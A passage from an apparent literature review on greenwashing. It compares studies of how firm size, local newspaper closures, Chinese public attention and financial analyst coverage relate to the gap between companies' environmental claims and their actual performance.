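Many greenwashing studies report a coefficient for firm size, even when they are mainly about something else. Three that used gap scores show how much the results vary. Yu and colleagues studied 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. *Green, blue or black, but washing* (Ruiz-Blanco, Romero and Fernandez-Feijoo, 2021) used 360 annual observations of the 100 largest listed American companies from 2013 to 2016. *The impacts of firm-level and country-level variables* (Erol and Çankaya, 2023) covered 326 companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of European shares, from 2009 to 2020.

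All three used the logarithm of total assets as their measure of size. A negative coefficient means that larger companies had lower greenwashing scores.

| Study | Greenwashing score | Coefficient for size | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Bloomberg disclosure minus Asset4 performance, standardised | −0.015 to 0.020 | Mostly not significant |
| Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues | Wording of reports minus Bloomberg ESG score, overall | −0.015 | Significant (p = 0.004) |
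| Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues | The same, environmental | −0.019 | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues | The same, social | −0.012 | Weak (p = 0.065) |
| Erol and Çankaya | Bloomberg disclosure minus Refinitiv performance, all ESG | −0.862 | Not significant |
| Erol and Çankaya | The same, environmental | −4.832 | Significant at the 1% level |
| Erol and Çankaya | The same, social | −1.429 | Not significant |
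| Erol and Çankaya | The same, governance | −3.661 | Significant at the 1% level |

The coefficients are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Erol and Çankaya's scores are differences between two scales that run from 0 to 100, while the other scores usually lie between −1 and 1. If the logarithms are natural, a company with ten times the assets of another would score at most about 6% of a standard deviation higher or lower in Yu and colleagues' study. In the American study, its overall score would be about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

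Most of the coefficients in the table are negative, which favours the view that large firms greenwash less, but the significant negative results come from two studies whose scores could have produced them even if large and small firms were equally honest. Earlier results are no more decisive. Marquis and Toffel's coefficient for sales was slightly negative, Kim and Lyon's for revenue was slightly positive, and neither was clearly different from zero.

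Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues measured a company's words by searching its report for sentences about topics such as water, emissions and human rights. A sentence counted once if it contained only words, twice if it included a number and three times if it included a sum of money. They then divided the total by the number of sentences in the report. A large company therefore doesn't score higher just because its report is long, so a is probably small.

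The other half of their score was a Bloomberg ESG rating, which they treated as a measure of what companies actually do. They say the rating starts from the information a company discloses, draws on other sources to check 120 indicators, and penalizes missing information. A large company with a full-time reporting team will have fewer gaps in its data, so b is probably large. This alone would produce a negative coefficient for size.

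Yu and colleagues also used a Bloomberg score based on companies' disclosures, but they used it to measure talk, whereas the American study subtracted it. If large companies score higher because they publish more, this raises the size coefficient in Yu and colleagues' study and lowers it in the American one, which could explain at least part of the difference between the two coefficients.

The problem also affects other results from the American study. Companies that followed the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used standard for sustainability reports, had overall greenwashing scores 0.081 lower than others. The guidelines may make companies more honest, but they also lead companies to publish more of the indicators that Bloomberg looks for, which would raise the rating and lower the greenwashing score. A company that replaces "we use less water" with "we use 4% less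 water" makes a claim that is easier to check, but it gets a higher score for its words and so looks more like a greenwasher.

Erol and Çankaya used almost the same data sources as Yu and colleagues, because Refinitiv's ratings succeeded Asset4's. The two studies' results may differ partly because Erol and Çankaya subtracted the raw scores, arguing that the agencies had already normalised them. Yu and colleagues standardised theirs because the two sets of scores had very different distributions, with an average of 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance. If the performance scores are also more spread out, and size raises both, the raw gap between them will tend to fall as companies grow.

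The European coefficients are difficult to reconcile. The coefficient for overall ESG (−0.862) is closer to zero than the separate coefficients for environmental, social and governance matters. If the overall score were a simple average of its parts, its coefficient would normally lie between theirs. Bloomberg and Refinitiv may weight the parts differently, a problem that Yu and colleagues avoided by reweighting the performance score to match the disclosure score. Erol and Çankaya also used a different method for the environmental score. The other coefficients come from comparing each company with itself in different years, so they reflect how greenwashing changed as a company grew, not how large companies differed from small ones. The environmental coefficient combines both comparisons.

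The American study also shows that size and visibility can have opposite relationships with a greenwashing score. Companies in industries that are well known to the public, such as retail, telecommunications and banking, had overall scores 0.035 higher than other companies. A tenfold increase in assets lowered the score by about the same amount. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues had expected well-known companies to score lower. They suggest that these companies might use their familiarity to influence the public and expect little punishment. A study that used size to measure visibility would have missed this difference. But the study classifies whole industries, so it counts even an obscure bank as visible and may not count a famous software company.

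### Why a control variable doesn't show the total effect

Most studies include firm size as a control variable, adjusting for it in order to study something else. Yu and colleagues studied whether independent directors and institutional investors restrain greenwashing, and Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues studied industries and reporting standards. Erol and Çankaya did hypothesize that larger companies would greenwash less, but they too estimated the effect of size alongside many other factors.

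Because the regression holds those other factors constant, the coefficient for size leaves out any effect that size has through them. For example, a large company is more likely to list its shares abroad, and foreign investors and stricter disclosure rules may make it more honest. That honesty would be an effect of size, but a regression that includes foreign listing counts it as an effect of the listing.

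Let d be the effect of size when foreign listing stays the same, m the extra chance of a foreign listing that comes with greater size, and e the effect of a foreign listing on the greenwashing score. The effect of size including this route is

d + m × e

In Yu and colleagues' results, the coefficient for size was −0.0147 before they included foreign listing and −0.0062 afterward. The coefficient for listing was −0.1661. These figures imply that each one-unit increase in log assets raised the chance of a foreign listing by about 5 percentage points. More than half of the apparent effect of size came through foreign listing.

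The table shows how adjusting for more factors changed the coefficient for size. The country factors are corruption, political rights and average income.

| Factors held constant | Coefficient for size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Company characteristics | −0.0147 | 0.0081 |
| Company characteristics and foreign listing | −0.0062 | 0.0080 |
| Company characteristics and country factors | −0.0070 | 0.0083 |
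| All of these | 0.0009 | 0.0084 |
| All of these, with different measures of profit and national development | 0.0183 | 0.0088 |

The top row is weak evidence that large companies greenwash less, and the bottom row is somewhat stronger evidence that they greenwash more. Both rows use the same data source and greenwashing score.

Adding more factors doesn't necessarily make an estimate better or worse. A company's home country can affect both its size and its ratings, and companies rarely move country because they have grown, so it makes sense to hold country constant. But foreign listing may be a result of size. A researcher who wants to know whether large companies greenwash more overall should leave it out, while one who wants to know whether size matters among companies with the same listing status should include it. Even the coefficient in the top row leaves out any effect size has through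 institutional investors or independent directors, because the regression controls for them.

The other studies also adjust for characteristics that vary with company size. Larger companies in the American sample were more likely to publish a separate sustainability report and to pay an outside firm to check it, and the regression adjusts for both. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for environmental damage, which rose with sales in their data. The size coefficients in these studies may be correct for companies that are alike in these respects, but they don't show whether the average large company is more honest than the average small one.

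### Samples of large companies

The smallest companies in these studies are still large by ordinary standards. In the American sample, the logarithm of assets runs from 9.28 to 14.76. If these are natural logarithms of millions of dollars, the smallest company had assets of about $11 billion and the largest about $2.6 trillion. Yu and colleagues drew their sample from an index that covers about 85% of the value of the world's stock markets. The European index includes companies that investors call small, but they are small only compared with other listed companies.

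Missing data can make the samples even more selective. Erol and Çankaya started with 580 companies and removed those with more than two years of missing data, which left 326 with unusually complete records going back to 2009. Yu and colleagues could calculate a greenwashing score for only 7,295 of their 9,625 annual observations, partly because they treated companies that disclosed nothing as missing. If smaller companies more often disclose nothing, the ones left in the sample disclose more than smaller companies in general. That would make small companies look more like greenwashers and hide the greenhushing that Wickert and colleagues expect of them.

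Studying a narrow range of sizes also hides any change that happens below that range. Greenwashing might become much more common as businesses grow from 10 employees to 1,000, because they hire their first marketing and sustainability staff, and then level off. A study of companies with at least $11 billion in assets would then correctly find no effect of size among them, but that result would not apply to small businesses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only large companies and leave open whether smaller ones are inclined to greenwash.

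## Whether press and public attention restrain greenwashing or provoke it

Comparing large and small companies can't easily separate the effect of scrutiny from the other effects of size. Researchers can get around this problem with a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one factor for some firms and not others. The decline of American local newspapers is one example, because some counties lost their reporters while others kept them. Evidence from newspaper closures suggests that the press restrains greenwashing, especially at large firms. Chinese studies of public attention disagree with each other, and some find that attention makes greenwashing worse.

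### Greenwashing after newspapers close

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When the Press Falls Silent*, found that American firms greenwashed more after local newspapers closed in their counties. The increase was greatest among large firms and firms with high reputations, and smaller among firms short of money. A later abstract, in the University of Glasgow's *Wards Accounting Seminar Series* (2026), describes a panel of firms from 2002 to 2017 and defines greenwashing as the gap between environmental disclosure and actual performance. In that version, closures also had a stronger effect in communities that scrutinised firms less and had fewer sources of local information online. Neither abstract gives the size of these effects.

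The usual method for such a study is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how greenwashing changed at firms in counties that lost a newspaper, then subtract the change at firms in counties that didn't. This removes trends that affected all firms, such as the growth of sustainability reporting. The gap scores below are invented.

| Firms | Score before | Score after | Change | Effect of closure |
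|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, newspaper closes | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Large, newspaper survives | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Small, newspaper closes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small, newspaper survives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |

In this example, newspaper closures raise greenwashing scores three times as much at large firms as at small ones, but large firms score lower both before and after the closures. The larger increase suggests that newspapers had been restraining large firms more, but it doesn't show that large firms greenwash more overall.

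This might happen because a firm exaggerates when its gain from overclaiming (G) exceeds its expected loss (pL). If a newspaper's closure cuts the visible firm's chance of exposure in the first example from 0.3 to 0.1, the firm's expected loss falls below its gain, and it starts to exaggerate. The obscure firm was already exaggerating and continues to, because reporters were hardly watching it even before the closure.

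This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Large firms seem to have held back partly because they feared exposure, as those who expect them to greenwash less would predict. But they also seem to have strongly wanted to look green, which became apparent when they became less afraid. In the model's terms, they had both a high G and a high pL.

### Whether the closures caused the change

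The comparison shows a causal effect only if both groups of firms would have followed the same trend without the closures. But newspapers don't close at random, and a county in economic decline may lose its newspaper at the same time as its firms cut their environmental spending. That would widen the gap between disclosure and performance even if reporters had never restrained those firms. Xu and colleagues found the same result after adjusting for local social and economic conditions, but a few county statistics may not capture everything that affects both newspapers and firms.

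Local newspapers depend heavily on advertising by local firms, so a large employer in trouble could help to close a newspaper by cutting its advertising. The firm's difficulties would then explain both the closure and the firm's neglect of the environment. This would happen mainly at large firms, where the effect was strongest. If struggling firms were responsible, however, greenwashing should have increased most at firms that were short of money, but Xu and colleagues found that it increased less at those firms.

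Lee, Wu and Bednar (2026), in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, use such a design to study 3,441 American public companies from 1996 to 2014. Seventy-six of the counties in their sample had a newspaper in decline, but only 18 lost it completely. In 33 it stopped publishing daily, in 22 it merged with another newspaper, and in three it moved online or became a zoned edition. Seven of the newspapers had covered 54 local companies in an average of 9.95 articles before the decline and 0.65 afterwards, so these companies lost most of their local coverage.

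Lee and colleagues checked that companies in the two groups had followed similar trends in the years before the newspapers declined. They also repeated the analysis 500 times, each time picking 76 counties at random and pretending that each had lost its newspaper in a random year. The real closures had an effect of 0.35 on the companies' social responsibility scores, while the false ones had effects close to zero. These checks make coincidence unlikely, but they may not rule out the effect of a local recession that happened at the same time as the closures.

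Lee and colleagues assigned each company to the county of its headquarters, but a large manufacturer that loses the newspaper near its head office might still face reporters near a dozen factories. Closures should therefore matter less to large firms, so it's somewhat surprising that Xu and colleagues found that they matter more. Perhaps reporters near the factories cover spills and smells, and only those near the head office check what a company says about itself.

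### Losing publicity as well as checks

A local newspaper both scrutinises companies and gives them publicity. Lee and colleagues interviewed 22 local journalists and 20 executives, and both groups described these two functions. The journalists saw themselves as watchdogs, but some also mentioned an understanding that they would report on local companies' good works. Earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues found that newspapers slant their coverage in favour of nearby companies, partly because these companies buy advertising. When a newspaper closes, a local company may therefore feel freer to exaggerate, or it may publicise itself more to replace the lost coverage.

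Lee and colleagues' main result better fits the explanation that companies need to replace lost coverage. They scored each company in six areas, including the environment, by counting its socially responsible practices and subtracting its irresponsible ones. The average score rose by 0.35, about 16% of a standard deviation, after a local newspaper declined. A technical check of the same data produced an overall effect of 1.47, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

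The response depended on how much five national newspapers covered the company. If the researchers standardised this measure, as their description of the results implies, the score rose by about 0.66 at companies with coverage one standard deviation above average and fell by about 0.10 at those one standard deviation below. The heavily covered companies also issued more press releases about their social responsibility. Several executives said they now published more of their own material because local newspapers no longer reported their stories.

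This can be reconciled with the finding that large and visible firms greenwash more after closures if those firms improved their conduct somewhat but improved their publicity more. The responsibility scores may also reflect new policies and programmes instead of lower emissions. However, the comparison weakens the simplest interpretation of Xu and colleagues' result. A large company's gap score might rise because it has escaped scrutiny, or because its communications department is working harder to get it noticed. The stronger effect in places with few online sources doesn't show which explanation is right, since a local website can both publicise a company and scrutinise it.

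Companies may also publish more after a local newspaper closes for reasons unrelated to their image. W. P. Carey Magazine describes research by White and Kim, who compared companies in cities that lost newspapers with similar companies in nearby cities. Those in the cities that lost newspapers voluntarily gave investors more information and were about 10% more likely to pay dividends. White and Kim suggest that managers were trying to maintain investors' trust. If managers disclosed more about the environment for the same reason, a gap score would count the extra disclosure as greenwashing unless the companies' performance ratings also rose.

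Cha, Chiou and Wu (2026), in *When the Watchdog Leaves, the Empire Shrinks*, studied American newspaper closures from 2003 to 2018 and found that chief executives overinvested less and made fewer and smaller acquisitions after a closure. This suggests that managers don't always behave worse when they lose press scrutiny. But acquisitions are far more conspicuous to investors than exaggerated claims about a recycling programme, so the finding may not apply to greenwashing.

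### Evidence from pollution and violations

Data on physical pollution avoid some of these problems. Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness*, found that toxic emissions rose by 10% at industrial plants in counties that lost a newspaper, compared with the same company's plants elsewhere. Because the comparison is between plants of the same company, a company-wide financial crisis or change of strategy can't easily explain the increase. The finding also offers another reason why gap scores might rise. A company could leave its environmental claims unchanged and still mislead the public more, because its plants now pollute more.

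Press Gazette reports similar evidence from a study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, environmental, labour, safety and other violations at corporate facilities increased by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The true increase in violations was probably larger, because the data included only detected violations and a closed newspaper can't expose any.

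These studies support the view that local newspapers restrain corporate misconduct, and they make it more plausible that companies fear exposure less after a newspaper closes. But they examine companies' conduct rather than their claims, and they don't show whether companies respond by exaggerating their records, polluting more, or both.

### Attention from small investors in China

Chinese researchers have studied forms of attention that involve much less checking. *Retail investor attention* (2025) uses 10,403 annual observations of listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2022. It measures the attention of retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money, by the number of searches for each company on Baidu, China's largest search engine. It measures greenwashing as a company's Bloomberg disclosure score minus its performance rating from the Chinese agency Huazheng.

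Companies greenwashed more in years when more people searched for them. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the search measure, or nearly four times as many searches, raised greenwashing by 5.8% of a standard deviation. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between famous and obscure companies can't explain the result. It also held when they measured attention by posts and comments on an investor forum run by EastMoney, a financial website.

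The analysis is most informative where it measures disclosure and performance separately. Disclosure scores rose by 0.363 for each unit increase in the logarithmic search measure, while performance ratings fell by a statistically insignificant 0.061. Companies appear to have responded to attention by publishing more, without improving their ratings. This could be because small investors reward companies for looking responsible but seldom check whether they are, or because companies were simply giving a curious public more information.

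Retail investors' attention had a larger effect on greenwashing at financially constrained companies. The coefficient was 0.020 for the more constrained half of the companies and a statistically insignificant 0.005 for the less constrained half. The researchers suggest that constrained companies try to look responsible because they need investors' money. They also found that greenwashing companies' financial results improved temporarily, so the strategy may have helped them. Attention from professional investors weakened the effect of retail attention, perhaps because professionals have the skills and data to test a company's claims.

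Causation could also run the other way, because a company that advertises its green record will attract more searches. One of two tests meant to address this problem used online platforms where investors can put questions to companies. A company's greenwashing score was about 12% of a standard deviation higher once investors had started to question it. But investors choose which companies to question, and a company that has just published an impressive sustainability report may receive more questions.

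They also predicted each company's attention from the average number of searches for other companies in its industry. They reasoned that investors who look up one steelmaker will also look up its competitors, and that searches for the competitors shouldn't otherwise affect the first company's greenwashing. The estimate was positive, but it was significant only at the 10% level and was seven times as large as the original. A new pollution rule or a scandal could increase searches for every steelmaker and also lead them all to publish more, in which case the estimate would still reflect a common cause rather than an effect of attention.

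### Public concern about pollution

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Public Environmental Attention and Corporate Greenwashing in China*, reached the opposite conclusion with much the same data sources. They counted how often people in each company's city searched Baidu for "environmental pollution". Companies in cities with more of these searches had lower greenwashing scores.

| | *Retail investor attention* | He and colleagues |
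|---|---|---|
| Years | 2011–2022 | 2011–2020 |
| Annual observations | 10,403 | 26,719 |
| What people searched for | The company | "Environmental pollution" |
| Greenwashing score | Bloomberg disclosure minus Huazheng rating | The same |
| Main comparison | Each company with itself over time | Companies in the same industry |
| Effect of one standard deviation more searches | 5.8% of a standard deviation more greenwashing | 6.1% of a standard deviation less greenwashing |

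The country, search engine and type of greenwashing score are the same, and the periods largely overlap, so these can't explain why the results differ. The difference in statistical method probably doesn't either, because before any adjustments greenwashing already correlated positively with searches for the company (0.066) and negatively with searches about pollution (−0.058). The main remaining explanations are that the two kinds of attention have different effects or that the samples differ in some important way.

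The samples are somewhat concerning. He and colleagues have more than twice as many observations as the other study over a shorter period, although both studies needed Bloomberg scores. They filled in missing data by hand from annual reports, which may have introduced errors. Their data on local income also look unreliable, because the lowest value for the logarithm of output per person is zero, which would mean one yuan per person a year. The zeros probably stand for missing figures, and the variable's average and spread suggest that they make up about a tenth of the observations.

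Reverse causation is a smaller problem for He and colleagues than differences between cities, because one company's greenwashing is unlikely to change how often a whole city searches for pollution. A strong environmental agency, for example, might both lead a city's residents to search more about pollution and make its companies more honest. To address this problem, He and colleagues predicted attention using the cube of the difference between a city's searches and its provincial average. The estimate hardly changed, but this variable comes from the same search data, so it can reflect the same differences between cities and isn't an independent source of variation.

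The two studies also differ on firm size. In He and colleagues' data, a company ten times as large as another had a greenwashing score about 0.58 standard deviations higher. In the study of retail investors, a company's score didn't change detectably as it grew. Large Chinese companies may greenwash more, or they may publish more than their ratings reflect. Comparing each company with itself over time removes permanent differences between companies, but it also removes most of the variation in size.

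Other Chinese studies have also found that public concern reduces greenwashing. Fu, Rasiah and colleagues (2025) found this among listed companies from 2012 to 2022 in *The influence of public environmental concern on corporate greenwashing*. Zhou and Chen (2024) found the same in *Public attention and "Environmental Disclosure Greenwashing"*, and that attention mattered more at companies under less institutional pressure.

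### Negative coverage and window dressing

Critical press coverage doesn't always lead a company to correct the fault reporters found. *Window Dressing in Impression Management* (2024) examines Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2010 and covers negative news of every kind, most of it unrelated to the environment. A company might respond to a story about faulty products by buying a wastewater treatment plant, which officials can inspect and newspapers can photograph.

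The researchers found that companies invested more in environmental equipment after bad publicity. They argue that many then left it idle to save money, or expanded production to recover the cost. Officials can easily verify that a company owns a treatment plant, but they rarely monitor its discharges continuously. The paper is inconsistent about pollution, since the researchers report a corresponding fall in emissions in the abstract but describe ineffective pollution control in the introduction. The increase in investment is therefore the more reliable finding. State ownership strengthened this increase, and institutional shareholders weakened it.

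This behaviour resembles decoupling, except that the company has bought the equipment. The subject of an article also matters, because an investigation of a company's accounts may hurt its reputation without making anyone more likely to test its wastewater. The company then needs approval more, but its environmental claims are no riskier than before.

Newspapers can also help companies greenwash by supplying flattering claims instead of checking them. Cao, Faff and colleagues, in *Who's Greenwashing Via the Media and What are the Consequences*, studied Chinese companies that ranked highly for corporate responsibility in the media. These companies tended to spend more on advertising and have poor environmental performance, and they appear to have benefited in the lending market. This doesn't show that they bought their places with advertising, because companies that sell to consumers might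 both advertise heavily and be better known to the people compiling the rankings.

### Investigators and spectators

These findings may be compatible if the effect of attention depends on whether the audience investigates or only watches. Reporters who compare a company's claims with its emissions make exposure more likely, while people who look up a share price or read a ranking increase the reward for looking good. Miller made a similar distinction in his study of press coverage of accounting fraud.

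When checks are rare, the visible firm from the first example has a 0.1 chance of exposure and expects a net gain of 5 from overclaiming. Suppose that new attention raises its gain from 10 to 13 and its possible loss from 50 to 60. If the new audience only watches, the chance of exposure stays at 0.1 and the expected net gain rises to 7. If the audience includes reporters who raise that chance to 0.3, the firm would expect to lose 5 by overclaiming. The expected net gain would stay at 5 if the chance of exposure rose to about 0.13, so a little investigation could offset the added incentive to overclaim.

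This explanation fits the newspaper closures, which removed investigators, and the study of retail investors, who mostly watch companies rather than investigate them. It also fits the finding that professional investors weaken retail investors' influence. Research on oil companies supports it too. According to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*, a 2012 study found that companies with social responsibility programmes were more likely to face press criticism after an oil spill. Jiao Luo, one of the researchers, said the media would notice when a company's conduct did not match its reputation. In the model's terms, a company that builds a green reputation is more likely to be exposed, but only where there are reporters to notice the mismatch.

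He and colleagues found that more internet searches for "environmental pollution" went with less greenwashing. This result is harder to explain, because people making such searches aren't investigating any company. They argue that public concern works indirectly, as worried residents put pressure on local governments, which then regulate companies more strictly. In their data, public concern had a stronger effect where the government paid more attention to the environment, where the rule of law was better, and at companies without political connections.

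Zhou and Chen's finding makes it less certain that the public works through institutions. If it did, attention should matter most where institutions are strong, but they found a stronger effect at companies under less institutional pressure. Their result is closer to the American one, in which newspapers mattered most where other scrutiny was weak. The studies may use different definitions of institutional pressure. Still, explaining both patterns requires a more precise account of when the public replaces officials and when it only alerts them.

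Greenwashing also rose when investors questioned companies directly on question-and-answer platforms, although this is more than watching and might have been expected to reduce it. Perhaps a question poses little risk to a company when the investor cannot verify the answer. An investor who asks about emissions and receives a paragraph about the company's values has drawn attention to the subject without making exposure much more likely. On this view, attention restrains greenwashing when the audience can compare the company's answers with the facts and penalize it for a mismatch.

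### Country and press freedom

Differences between the American and Chinese press could also explain some of the results. Zhong and Bastos interviewed 20 staff members at Qinghai News, a local outlet in western China, and describe a newsroom dedicated to state propaganda, with low pay and little independence. Lingua Sinica's *Paper Cuts* explains that many Chinese newspapers announce a "suspension" instead of a closure, for political and regulatory reasons. If a newspaper like Qinghai News stopped publishing, local companies would lose publicity, but the scrutiny they face might hardly change. The American result may therefore not apply to China.

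Chinese reporters do sometimes investigate greenwashing. The newspaper *Southern Weekly* compiled lists of offending companies and in 2012 published its ten most common signs. The study of window dressing also depends on newspapers having published many negative stories about companies. Press freedom varies between subjects and outlets, so a count of articles about a Chinese company could include a reporter's investigation, coverage from an official campaign and a reprinted press release.

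The studies also cover different periods, which matters. The data on window dressing end in 2010, only two years after China's environmental regulator began to require companies to disclose environmental information. Early in that decade, buying equipment may have made a company look greener than writing a report, because fewer readers expected one. By the time of the Baidu studies, companies routinely published sustainability reports and could use them to respond to attention, and researchers could measure those reports with disclosure scores.

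The evidence that removing reporters increases greenwashing comes from the United States, and the evidence that small investors encourage it comes from China. The contrast between investigators and spectators therefore partly overlaps with the contrast between countries. The two Baidu studies are the best guide to whether the kind of audience matters within one country, but they use searches about pollution or share prices, which don't directly measure whether anyone investigates a firm's pollution.

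## Whether financial analysts act as monitors or as a source of pressure

Financial analysts know a lot about the companies they cover, so they could help detect and restrain greenwashing. But they also set expectations for profits, and managers who struggle to meet those expectations may cut environmental spending without changing their environmental claims. Researchers call these possibilities the monitoring hypothesis and the pressure hypothesis.

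Most of the research concerns sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and investment banks. They forecast a company's earnings, publish reports about it and advise investors whether to buy its shares. They also question its managers on conference calls, usually every quarter.

### How an analyst could expose a false claim

Suppose a steelmaker claims to have cut its emissions by a fifth. An analyst who forecasts its profits already has estimates of how much steel it makes and how much coal it buys. If neither has changed, she has reason to doubt the claim. She can ask about it in front of other investors, write about it in her next report or advise her clients to sell. Her report also saves investors and journalists the work of finding the contradiction themselves.

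Analysts rarely ask about the environment. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) found environmental questions in only 134 of 1,995 transcripts of American conference calls, or about 7%. *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Adhikari, 2016) cites a 1997 study in which environmental and social policies ranked 37th out of 39 non-financial factors that analysts used to forecast earnings. Analysts have since paid more attention to the subject. About 27,000 analyst reports in 2013 discussed a company's environmental performance, according to research cited by Jing and colleagues.

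*Watchdogs or Enablers?* (2024), a study of Chinese companies, gives several reasons why analysts may not challenge a false claim. An analyst who notices one may keep quiet because her employer wants the company's investment banking business, or because she depends on the company's managers for information. Analysts may also fail to notice a false claim, because they are experts in finance and may know too little about environmental measurement to judge it.

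### How earnings targets could encourage greenwashing

If analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 per share for a company with 100 million shares, and the company is heading for $0.98, it will fall $2 million short. Ignoring tax, its managers could close the gap by postponing $2 million of maintenance on its pollution filters. Cancelling the sustainability report might save only $200,000, so they have more reason to postpone the maintenance than to cancel the report.

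*Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2014) cites a survey of 401 American financial executives in which 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. The answers concern spending in general, so they don't show how often managers cut or delay environmental projects.

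In the earlier model of a firm's choice, the same analyst can make overclaiming riskier and improvement more expensive. The visible firm gains 10 from looking green, loses 50 if exposed, and must spend 8 to improve. If analysts raise its chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.18, the expected value of overclaiming falls from 5 to 1. Improving is worth 2, so the firm now improves. But if the spending makes it miss its earnings forecast, and this costs it another 4, improving is worth −2 and the firm overclaims.

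### Why researchers study brokerage closures

Analysts choose which companies to follow, so comparing companies that have many analysts with those that have few can mislead. In Adhikari's data on American companies from 2001 to 2011, those with more analysts had higher social responsibility scores. But when he compared each company with itself over time, it tended to have lower scores when more analysts followed it.

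Closures and mergers of brokerage firms offer a way around this problem, because they cause companies to lose analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies' own conduct. A brokerage may close its research department because its trading revenue has fallen, and every company it followed then loses an analyst. When two brokerages merge, they often have two analysts on the same company and dismiss one. Irani and Oesch describe the 1997 merger of Morgan Stanley, which had 89 analysts, and Dean Witter Reynolds, which had 39. Both firms followed 180 of the same companies. The merged firm kept 78 analysts from Morgan Stanley but only six from Dean Witter, and those six continued to cover just 11 of the 180 companies, so most of the 180 lost an analyst.

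Researchers compare companies that lost analysts when a brokerage closed with similar companies that kept theirs, much as others have done with newspaper closures. An advantage of studying brokerages is that the companies being compared are less likely to have caused the closure. A large employer's troubles can help to close a local newspaper, but a brokerage follows hundreds of companies and is unlikely to close because of one.

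Losing an analyst can still affect a company in ways unrelated to monitoring. Derrien and Kecskés found in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* that companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets and their financing by 2.0%, compared with similar companies that didn't. They argue that investors know less about such companies and charge them more for capital. A company might therefore pollute more because it can't afford a new filter, even if no analyst had ever asked about its emissions.

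### What changed when companies lost an analyst

Benlemlih, Bitar and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Disclosure*, found that analyst coverage improves the quantity and quality of a company's environmental disclosure equally. The improvement was particularly clear at companies that did a lot of environmental damage and at those covered by more experienced analysts. The table compares this result with those of three other studies of brokerage closures or mergers.

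| Study | Events and companies | Outcome | After the loss of an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | 35 closures and mergers, 1999–2011; 254 affected companies | Toxic emissions | Up by 0.361 on a logarithmic scale (13% of a standard deviation) |
| Benlemlih and colleagues | Closures and mergers | Environmental disclosure | Lower quantity and quality |
| Adhikari | Closures and mergers, 2001–2008; 278 matched pairs | Social responsibility score | Up by 0.232 (11.8% of a standard deviation) |
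| Irani and Oesch | 13 mergers, 1994–2005; 1,266 affected companies | Manipulation through accounting entries | Up by 0.043 (9% of a standard deviation) |
| Irani and Oesch | The same | Manipulation through business decisions | Down by 0.095 |

The rise in toxic emissions is the strongest evidence for monitoring. Jing and colleagues report a rise of 36%, but it is about 43% if they used natural logarithms. It came mainly from companies that had polluted little. For a company that released 10,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year, a 43% rise would be 4,300 pounds, while the average company in the sample released 2.26 million pounds. Emissions relative to sales rose by a similar amount, so higher production doesn't explain the rise. The increase was larger at companies whose plants were far from the EPA's regional offices and at companies with weaker corporate governance, as one would expect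 if analysts had been making up for a lack of other checks.

Jing and colleagues also found that these companies faced fewer environmental questions on conference calls, which supports the monitoring explanation. The companies spent less on environmental protection and filed fewer green patents, but this would also happen if they had simply found it harder to raise money.

Findings on that spending conflict. Dong, He and colleagues found in *The Dual Roles of Analysts in Shaping Green Investment Strategies* that greater analyst coverage led companies to spend less on reducing pollution and on green innovation. Greater coverage was also associated with more investment in green physical assets and more acquisitions of green businesses. For example, a company might buy a solar farm, which looks good in an annual report, while neglecting its pollution filters.

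Irani and Oesch studied how managers manipulate earnings, not environmental claims. Managers can raise reported profit by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing the company's operations, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Companies that lost an analyst adjusted their estimates more and changed their operations less. The researchers infer that analysts discourage accounting manipulation but push managers towards changing operations, which is harder to detect.

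These effects look implausibly large. Both measures are fractions of a company's assets in the previous year, so a change of 0.095 would equal nearly a tenth of those assets, yet the affected companies lost an average of only 0.63 analysts relative to the others. The direction of the effects is more credible. If environmental reporting works in the same way, analysts might deter a company from publishing a false emissions figure while encouraging it to cut the spending that would have lowered its emissions.

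### Why emissions and ratings give different answers

Jing and colleagues found that companies behaved worse after losing an analyst, while Adhikari found that their social responsibility scores improved. Both studies used the same kinds of event over overlapping periods, so the difference probably has more to do with what each measured. Adhikari's score subtracts a company's recorded faults from its recorded strengths in four areas: community, diversity, environment and human rights. A new charity programme could raise a company's score even if its factories polluted more than before. In research cited by Jing and colleagues, the environmental part of this rating had a correlation of only −0.17 with toxic emissions.

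Both results could also arise because analysts work for investors. Toxic emissions can lead to fines and lawsuits, so analysts have a financial reason to ask about them. A charity programme costs money and may bring shareholders nothing, so analysts have a reason to discourage it. Adhikari favours this explanation and found that scores rose most at companies with plenty of cash. Other studies of brokerages also fit it. Chen, Harford and Lin (2014) found that companies that lost an analyst overpaid their chief executives more and made more acquisitions that destroyed value, while Abdulsalam, in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, found that such companies treated their employees better. If this explanation is right, analysts will check environmental claims that could cost investors money if false, and ignore many of the others.

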